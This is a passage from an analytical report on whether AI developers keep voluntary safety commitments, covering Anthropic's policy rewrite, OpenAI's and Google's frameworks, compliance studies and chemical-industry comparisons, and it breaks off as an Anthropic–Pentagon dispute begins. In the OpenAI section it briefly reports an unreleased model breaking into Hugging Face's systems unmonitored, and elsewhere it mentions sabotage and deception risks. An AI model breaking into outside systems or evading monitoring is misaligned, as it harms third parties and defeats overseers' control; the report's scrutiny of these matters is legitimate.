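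Crossing this threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. An appendix on competitors requires it to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it still believes it has a significant lead. Delaying shrinks that lead, so a long enough delay would end the obligation. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already make such an argument, and it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

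The appendix requires no delay when a careless rival is close behind, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. One of these conditions is probably normal in a competitive industry, and Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation in the appendix applies. In the previous section's cost formula, the chance that no exit applies may therefore be quite small. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it pointed out in a note on the April 2026 revision that it is always free to do so, as any company is.

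The procedural promises are much firmer. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, let staff report violations anonymously, and hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. Readers can tell if the company breaks some of these promises. Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. It must publish changes to the policy by the day they take effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

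OpenAI's framework is more direct about what must happen before a release, but less direct about how anyone will know it has happened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a close reading of the 2025 text, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards are good enough. The post also noted that the framework contains hardly anything about the tests of a model's capabilities, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, the most serious trigger in the document.

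OpenAI had required tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The same revision also made those tests optional, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later listed "harmful manipulation" as a category of risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to comply with the law.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, found the latest version an improvement, with a higher security standard. But it called the new governance section thin and objected that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The latest version was the only update that Google published without a press release. Google DeepMind says on its website that it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so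 unless a law requires it, the company decides when to involve outsiders.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" than its predecessor. That predecessor, from February 2025, contained an exit clause that does not look like one. It classed a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's would no longer have been unique, and the limit would not have applied. Words such as "uniquely" and "marginal" can therefore release a company from a limit because of what its rivals have done, without mentioning rivals.

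xAI (2026) starts from the behaviour of individual models, which it sorts into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities that have both harmless and harmful uses. Testers can measure these fairly directly, but a reader still has to look for the result that would make xAI hold a model back. The previous version shows why verbs deserve attention. In August 2025, xAI (2025) set out thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. Some of them were quite exact, such as a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous questions put to it. But a company that "may" use a threshold keeps its word whether it uses it or not.

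### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

Earlier versions of a policy show how a company changed a limit as it came closer to applying. The best documented case is Anthropic's. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company called the document "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this with the current policy, which lists recommendations for the whole industry but says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

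Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year and thought that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He also accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But a footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's own summary now omits that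 footnote and describes the old policy as applying regardless of what rivals did.

Critics answered that employees had presented the policy as a firm promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic staff had called it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, who had seemed clear and consistent. Another commenter disputed that exception, pointing out that Karnofsky had written *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, the Carnegie primer. If recruits and officials heard the staff's version and never saw the footnote, Anthropic got credit for a stronger promise than it had made.

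At first sight the timing looks bad for Anthropic, because critics can say it dropped the limit just as the limit was about to matter. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published the rewritten policy two weeks later.

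Three facts weaken that inference. Karnofsky says he was campaigning for the change about a year earlier. At that threshold, the old policy's requirements included a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, which is much less demanding than a pause. And Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. A company trying mainly to escape the requirement would have had little reason to do that.

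Internal drafts from early 2025 that dealt with careless rivals would support Anthropic's account, whereas internal forecasts of how many months of sales a pause would cost would support the critics. Outsiders are unlikely to see either. They may see what Anthropic does if it ever has a highly capable model and a clear lead, because the argument about rivals would then no longer apply. A company that meant the argument would delay, while one that had used it as an excuse would probably claim that its lead was not clear.

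Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each of the three smaller revisions, but all three made a requirement easier to meet around the time that it became awkward. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying the short deadline led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below, saying that capabilities do not come in neat levels. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It said that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees able to steal a model.

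Other changes gave the company less freedom. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in its governance, the power to request outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. These additions mostly affect what Anthropic has to disclose and to whom, whereas the unilateral pause would have limited what it could build and been far more expensive. Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and increase transparency and accountability. That description is accurate but incomplete, because a company can be more open about its decisions while promising less about what it will decide.

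*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out the same trade in the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic says that falling short of these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but also that they are not hard commitments. In signalling theory terms, the company has tied its hands, but only by putting its reputation at risk.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

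In April 2025, before it had classed any model as High, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

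OpenAI's reasoning resembles Anthropic's. Once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, one company's strict safeguards prevent less harm and mainly send customers to the competitor. Fortune reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, saw OpenAI's policy as part of an accelerating race to the bottom. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival does little to answer him, because OpenAI could cut its safeguards a long way and still meet the condition if the rival has almost none.

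The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment is more useful because it creates a public event that outsiders can examine. Anthropic's duty to delay may never begin, and nobody has to announce that. If OpenAI used the clause, named the rival and published its reasoning, and outside experts agreed that the rival's model already made the harm easy to do, OpenAI's explanation would look good. OpenAI would look much worse if it lowered its safeguards by rewriting the framework, because it would have avoided its own conditions.

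OpenAI is now revising the framework, though for other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the revision in August 2026 after finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and after another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The 2025 text had left OpenAI's response to a model at the Critical level unsettled. Early evidence suggests that the rules are getting stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI also admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

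### Military bans and the promise to stop competing

Companies can withdraw a limit on use by deleting a line from a policy. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, as The Intercept reported two days later. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. A spokesperson said the company wanted clearer, more universal rules and wanted to allow some national-security uses, such as work on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This explanation implies that the old ban was too broad and doesn't cite competition from less careful rivals.

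Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected that the remaining language was vague and that it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce it. In December 2024 the company announced a partnership with the arms manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones. This supports the critics on one point, since the deletion opened a market that OpenAI entered within a year. Whether the company gave up its whole objection to military work or only the part it thought mistaken depends on what it has since refused. If it turned down a profitable contract because of the remaining weapons ban, that would be good evidence for its account.

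In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The company responded with a pledge not to pursue certain applications, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas, so the pledge never ruled out all defence contracts.

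Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Human Rights Watch criticised the company for abandoning its own red lines. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on the day of the deletion. Someone who followed only the framework would have seen Google's safety policy grow more detailed and missed that the list was gone.

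The withdrawal of a pledge is also evidence of whether it had any effect while it was in force. If the pledge had never restricted anyone, Google would have had little reason to attract bad publicity by removing it. It may have kept the company out of some deals, or given employees an argument against them, and so constrained it until 2025. Or Google may already have been doing whatever it wanted and deleted the list to please a new administration in Washington. Contracts that the old wording would clearly have excluded, signed soon after the change, would favour the first explanation, while the absence of such contracts over several years would favour the second. The reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) identified the industry's turn to military uses since 2024 as an emerging risk of harm, but a general trend does not show which contracts a particular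 sentence had blocked.

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This limit is unusual because a careful rival would bring it into force, whereas a rival's conduct usually releases a company from its limit.

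Unlike Google, OpenAI could carry on without deleting anything, because its charter lets the company judge whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough, and work out the details case by case. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions. It could argue that none has, or that helping one competitor would leave the lead to a third that is less careful. Critics can object that OpenAI should discuss a promise about the end of the race as that end approaches, and that a company that wants to win will never find its rivals careful enough. Publishing criteria and applying them to named competitors would help OpenAI's case. The critics' reading would be more likely if OpenAI regularly told investors that powerful AI was only a few years away but never discussed who else might build it safely.

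### Exact promises broken, vague ones kept

The wording of a limit shows what a company is still free to do, but not what it will do. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that applied only to models not yet in development, and promised to update it within three months. That promise was about as clear as a commitment can be, because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether xAI met it. Keeping it would have taken a few weeks of staff time. The next version is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the draft.

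Anthropic's roadmap goals are much softer. In February 2026 the company set a target of building an internal method for getting past its own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Although Anthropic graded its own work and had chosen a goal it wanted to reach in any case, it did what it had said it would try to do.

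Wording still matters because a specific promise makes a breach easier to prove. xAI's missed deadline is easy to point out because xAI named a date, and Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 was a breach only because its policy had specified three months. If either company had promised to act "in due course", nobody could have shown that it was late. A simple count of broken promises therefore favors the companies that made the vaguest ones.

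## Studies of whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defined what keeping each of the eight promises on the White House list would look like, then scored all sixteen companies that had signed it. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

### The White House commitments

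The researchers broke the list into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One was whether the company offers bounties or prizes to people who report weaknesses, and another was whether it gives only staff who need it access to model weights. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

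Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using documents published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 (75.6%) and settled the rest with their colleagues. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

On average the companies scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments were:

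| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 23% |

Wang and colleagues give the average score for securing model weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company that gets full marks in one place and zero in another. Security is the weakest area on either figure, but a zero means only that the company published no evidence. The researchers acknowledge that developers have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights, but argue that because each security indicator was met by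 at least one company, the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The low score for rewarding outsiders, where half of the sixteen companies scored zero, is harder to excuse. A bounty works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to publicize it.

Companies sometimes claimed more credit than the researchers gave them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was public. Salesforce, which sells business software, pointed to its bounty programme without saying that it covered its AI systems. The researchers were also lenient in places. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though they thought encryption on its platforms prevents the detection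 of abuse.

### Did companies do the cheap things?

Many of the points that nearly every company earned were for things they would probably have done anyway. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since describing a product's abilities also advertises it, but only five published safety evaluations. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the institute access to their models for risk assessments.

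Seven companies showed that they had red-teamed their own models for dangerous behaviour, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every area of risk that the commitment names. The score for marking AI-generated content is very high partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that did still averaged 83.9%, better than on any other commitment. Six of those eight had helped to write the standard they were following, as members of the steering committee of the industry body that sets it.

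Cost alone does not explain which items companies met. Nobody has estimated what each item would cost each company, and some that look cheap went unmet. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, which Google could easily afford to do. A bounty programme also costs very little compared with training a model. Companies may instead have done what their marketing, product or standards teams already wanted to do. An item that all sixteen companies met cannot be used to tell whether a company was committed or only performing, whatever the item cost.

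### What the companies would have done anyway

The study cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because it scored each signatory only once, after July 2023, and scored no similar companies that had refused to sign. The researchers also supplemented their reading with an automated search for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so work that was under way before the signing could earn a point.

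Suppose the signatories' average rose from 35% in 2022 to 53% in 2024, while the average for comparable companies that signed nothing rose from 30% to 45%. Only the 53% is real, and the other figures are invented to illustrate the missing data. The signatories improved by 18 points and the others by 15. If both groups would have improved equally without the signing, it accounts for 3 of the signatories' 18 points, and public pressure, competition and better tools account for the other 15.

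The seven companies in the first round averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight in the second. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, though the evidence is limited. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%, but most members are also large and rich enough to pay people to write reports. The researchers recommend that companies report what they have done within a set period after a promise, for example six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promise changed what they did.

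### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments of 2024 contain one promise that is much easier to check. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories as the deadline passed and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

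Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, at one point named seven signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu. It treated IBM and Samsung as partial cases, because IBM had only summarised its existing rules and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. Nvidia later published a framework, and METR moved it to the list of companies that had complied. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the twenty as in default that November, including all three Chinese signatories. So twelve companies had kept the promise nine months after it fell due.

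Publishing a framework shows little about a company's commitment, but companies that still have none a year later have failed to keep a very easy promise. Some may have had an excuse, such as no longer building frontier models. Companies also made a more expensive promise in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. Outsiders have practically no way to check this, because each company judges its own models and need not announce that it has cancelled one.

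The frameworks that companies did publish are mostly too loose for anyone to check whether companies follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover only what companies wrote and predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework in February 2026.

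Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, since a standard borrowed from nuclear power could seem unfair to a young industry. That company would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Most companies did not describe a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

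Appointing a risk officer is another inexpensive step that companies have left undone, since the salary is tiny next to the cost of a training run. The larger potential cost is that an officer with real authority could delay a profitable release, and leaders may be reluctant to give anyone that power.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on their conduct as well as their documents, using 37 indicators in six areas that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to the protection of whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged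 their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

The table sets the results beside those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the record on Seoul.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Signed and published |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Signed and published |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Signed and published |
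| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Signed and published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | Signed and published |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Signed, not published |

The best score is a C+. The indicators and some of the reviewers changed between the two editions, so small changes in score mean little. Still, Anthropic's score hardly moved in a year when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, a retreat that one reviewer wrote had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A promise to pause is a small part of the 37 indicators, and better testing or fuller disclosure can offset its loss in the average. The overall grade can therefore hide the loss of a costly commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities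 grow* (2026) looked past the grade and took the weakened pause pledges of four leading companies as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

Companies did best at sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. They did worst at preparing for AI that people might lose control of, where none of the nine companies got more than a D+. This fits the suspicion that companies do what is easy, since publishing a document takes less work than solving a research problem. Another explanation is that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, in which case even a company willing to do the work would score badly.

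According to the Future of Life Institute, the index also gave the four companies without a framework a slightly better grade in that area because they had signed relevant commitments, though one reviewer called these commitments generic. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the commitment to publish a framework but had not published one. If outsiders give credit for signing a commitment and don't take any away for breaking it, a company that only wants to look committed has a reason to sign every one.

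The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of its reviewers are well-known critics of the industry, which is a reason to read the absolute grades cautiously. It also admits that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true, which works in the companies' favour.

### Two promises that outsiders could check

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The promise was costly because the team would use chips that could otherwise have trained or run products.

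The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI also said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. Neither statement included how much computing power the team had received.

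OpenAI could argue that it promised only a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, which would be just 4% of its total if that total grew fivefold. The announcement also didn't require equal instalments, so most of the computing power could have come in 2026 or 2027. But OpenAI closed the team in the first year, so it is difficult to see how it meant to deliver the computing power later, unless it counts other safety work towards the promise. A published figure for that work would largely settle the argument.

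The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant new public release covered by the commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a *model card*, the document that usually describes a model's tests and limitations. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and that it had tested the model and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that the card contained too little to judge the model's safety, and Google added more detail later that month.

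In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. The Seoul commitments include transparency but set no deadline for publishing a model card, so Google had a fair argument there. Its argument about the White House promise is weaker, because paying customers could already use the "experimental" model. If a company can exempt a release by changing its label, it can choose which releases the promise covers.

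Keeping its promise would have required much more of OpenAI than of Google. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power was worth a great deal, and commercial pressure gave the company an obvious motive to keep it. Google had to finish a document or delay a launch by about three weeks. Google's lapse therefore did much less damage to safety research, but it may be stronger evidence of the company's priorities, because Google failed to keep even a small promise when it was in a hurry.

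### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Unlike the AI studies, studies of older industries can include many companies that made no promise. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. In its early years the programme had no compulsory outside inspection and no explicit penalties.

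King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the US Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report every year by law, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Heavier polluters were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

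Companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't in ways that also affected their later pollution. For example, a company with old plants might have joined because it had a bad reputation, then improved slowly because old plants are expensive to clean up. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used statistical methods designed to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

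It is unclear why a promise to pollute less would lead to more pollution, but membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the plants. If so, a promise made for show can be worse than no promise, because it reduces scrutiny that would otherwise have changed the company's conduct.

The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the people downwind. So the programme may have worked where it taught members to do something already in their interest. By the same reasoning, AI developers would probably keep promises to protect their weights from theft better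 than promises to limit risks that fall mostly on the public.

Penalties also seem to affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that they tended to attract heavier polluters unless they had real sanctions, such as expulsion. Signalling theory predicts this, since a company that only wants to look responsible has the most to gain from a label it can keep even if it breaks its promises.

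The chemical association made independent certification compulsory in the mid-2000s, after the years covered by the pollution studies, so their results apply to the programme before certification was required. Certification should make it harder for a member to ignore the codes entirely. But the auditors examine a company's management procedures, responsibilities and records, and these can all be in order while its emissions stay the same. The yearly or so check by an outside firm on whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures has the same limitation.

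### When companies follow through

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. It covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

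Close inspection seems to help companies keep their promises, while explicit threats seem to make them less likely to do so. A plausible explanation is that a threatened company promises whatever will end the threat, whereas a company that volunteers has its own motive, which inspection helps sustain. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. AI developers in 2023 faced nearly the reverse of the conditions that seem to help, since the government that asked them to sign was considering rules and had no inspectors to send.

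A company can also make a promise without changing the documents that govern it. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to serving customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said the chief executive had approved it without a board vote. Boards normally vote on major changes of direction, so the chief executives probably did not regard the statement as one.

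Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) followed this up in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reading the governance documents of more than 100 signatories. Most companies' guidelines still put shareholders first, and directors' pay still depended on shareholder value. When shareholders asked how the company would carry out the statement, companies commonly answered that it required no changes, often because they were already treating everybody well. They may have been sincere, but they were conceding that signing made no difference to their conduct. The study had no comparison group, but it hardly needed one to show that the documents had not changed.

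An outsider can test an AI company the same way, by checking whether its board approved a limit and whether the company then changed its charter, executive bonuses or committee powers. Anthropic does better on this test than the Roundtable's signatories, because its board has to approve changes to its safety policy. The test gives little evidence of what the company will do when the policy becomes expensive.

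The evidence on deadlines comes from climate policy. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, Nature Climate Change) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 (about 9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them, so readers could not find out what had happened.

The failure rate is 12% if one leaves out the companies that went silent and 39% if one counts them as failures. Studies of AI companies face a similar choice whenever a developer rewrites a promise before it falls due, as Anthropic did with its promise to define ASL-4. They can either exclude the promise or count it as broken.

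Companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. The press covered the failures of only three of the 88, and the researchers detected no significant effect on share prices, the tone of news coverage or environmental ratings. Companies' coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced their targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target without being committed to it. Still, about three-fifths of the companies met their targets. The study does not separate those that cared about the result from those that had chosen targets they expected to meet anyway.

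### From thousands of plants to a handful of developers

Researchers cannot simply repeat the chemical studies on AI companies, because there are too few companies and no good comparison group. In the Future of Life Institute's index of nine developers, the seven that signed the Seoul commitments average 1.45 and the two that did not average 0.67. Both non-signatories are Chinese, so the gap might reflect the country, the language of their documents or a tradition of leaving safety to the state, rather than signing. The third Chinese company, Z.ai, did sign, but its score of 0.88 was almost the same as the 0.87 of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Mistral had the lowest score of the nine even though it signed.

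The comparison is also unreliable because AI companies influence one another, whereas one chemical plant's filters don't affect whether a plant in another state installs them. If Anthropic publishes a safety framework and OpenAI copies it, OpenAI's behavior no longer shows what would happen without Anthropic's promise. The commitment may have had a large effect that comparing the two companies would miss.

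Researchers studying the chemical industry could also measure outcomes. Every plant above a certain size had to report its toxic releases in kilograms or pounds, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, so a plant's certification could be compared with its emissions. No equivalent data exist for AI developers. Studies of AI companies mostly score documents that the companies write themselves. Those scores can't be checked against outcomes in the same way, because the disaster that a capability limit is supposed to prevent may never happen even if every company ignores its limits.

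Broken promises are easier to spot in AI because there are few large developers. Most of the 88 companies that missed their climate targets went unnoticed because hardly anybody was checking, whereas journalists were asking about Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card within two weeks. But in both the OpenAI and the Google case, the only visible consequences were critical articles and letters. The finding that companies gain more from announcing a promise than they lose from breaking it may therefore apply to AI too, even though people notice the broken promises.

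The findings about motives probably apply best to AI companies, because they do not depend on the number of companies. Promises worked better when keeping them also protected the company, when inspectors were already watching, and when the scheme could punish its members. For a single AI developer, the closest substitute for a comparison group of non-members is the company's own earlier plans. If a June 2023 budget gave safety research 5% of OpenAI's computing power and the records for the following year showed 15%, the promise would have increased safety research's share even though the company fell short of the promised 20%. If the records still showed 5%, the promise would have changed nothing.

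## Refusing military uses: Anthropic, its rivals and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all American AI companies. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, puts the value at up to $200 million each. The Pentagon then demanded that its suppliers allow all lawful uses of their models, and Anthropic refused. The dispute provides a group of similar companies facing the same choice, which studies of voluntary commitments have mostly lacked. It also produced the kind of sworn statements and private emails that outsiders rarely see.

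### An ultimatum before the refusal

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave military users a looser policy than its ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence gathering. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while those two restrictions were in force.

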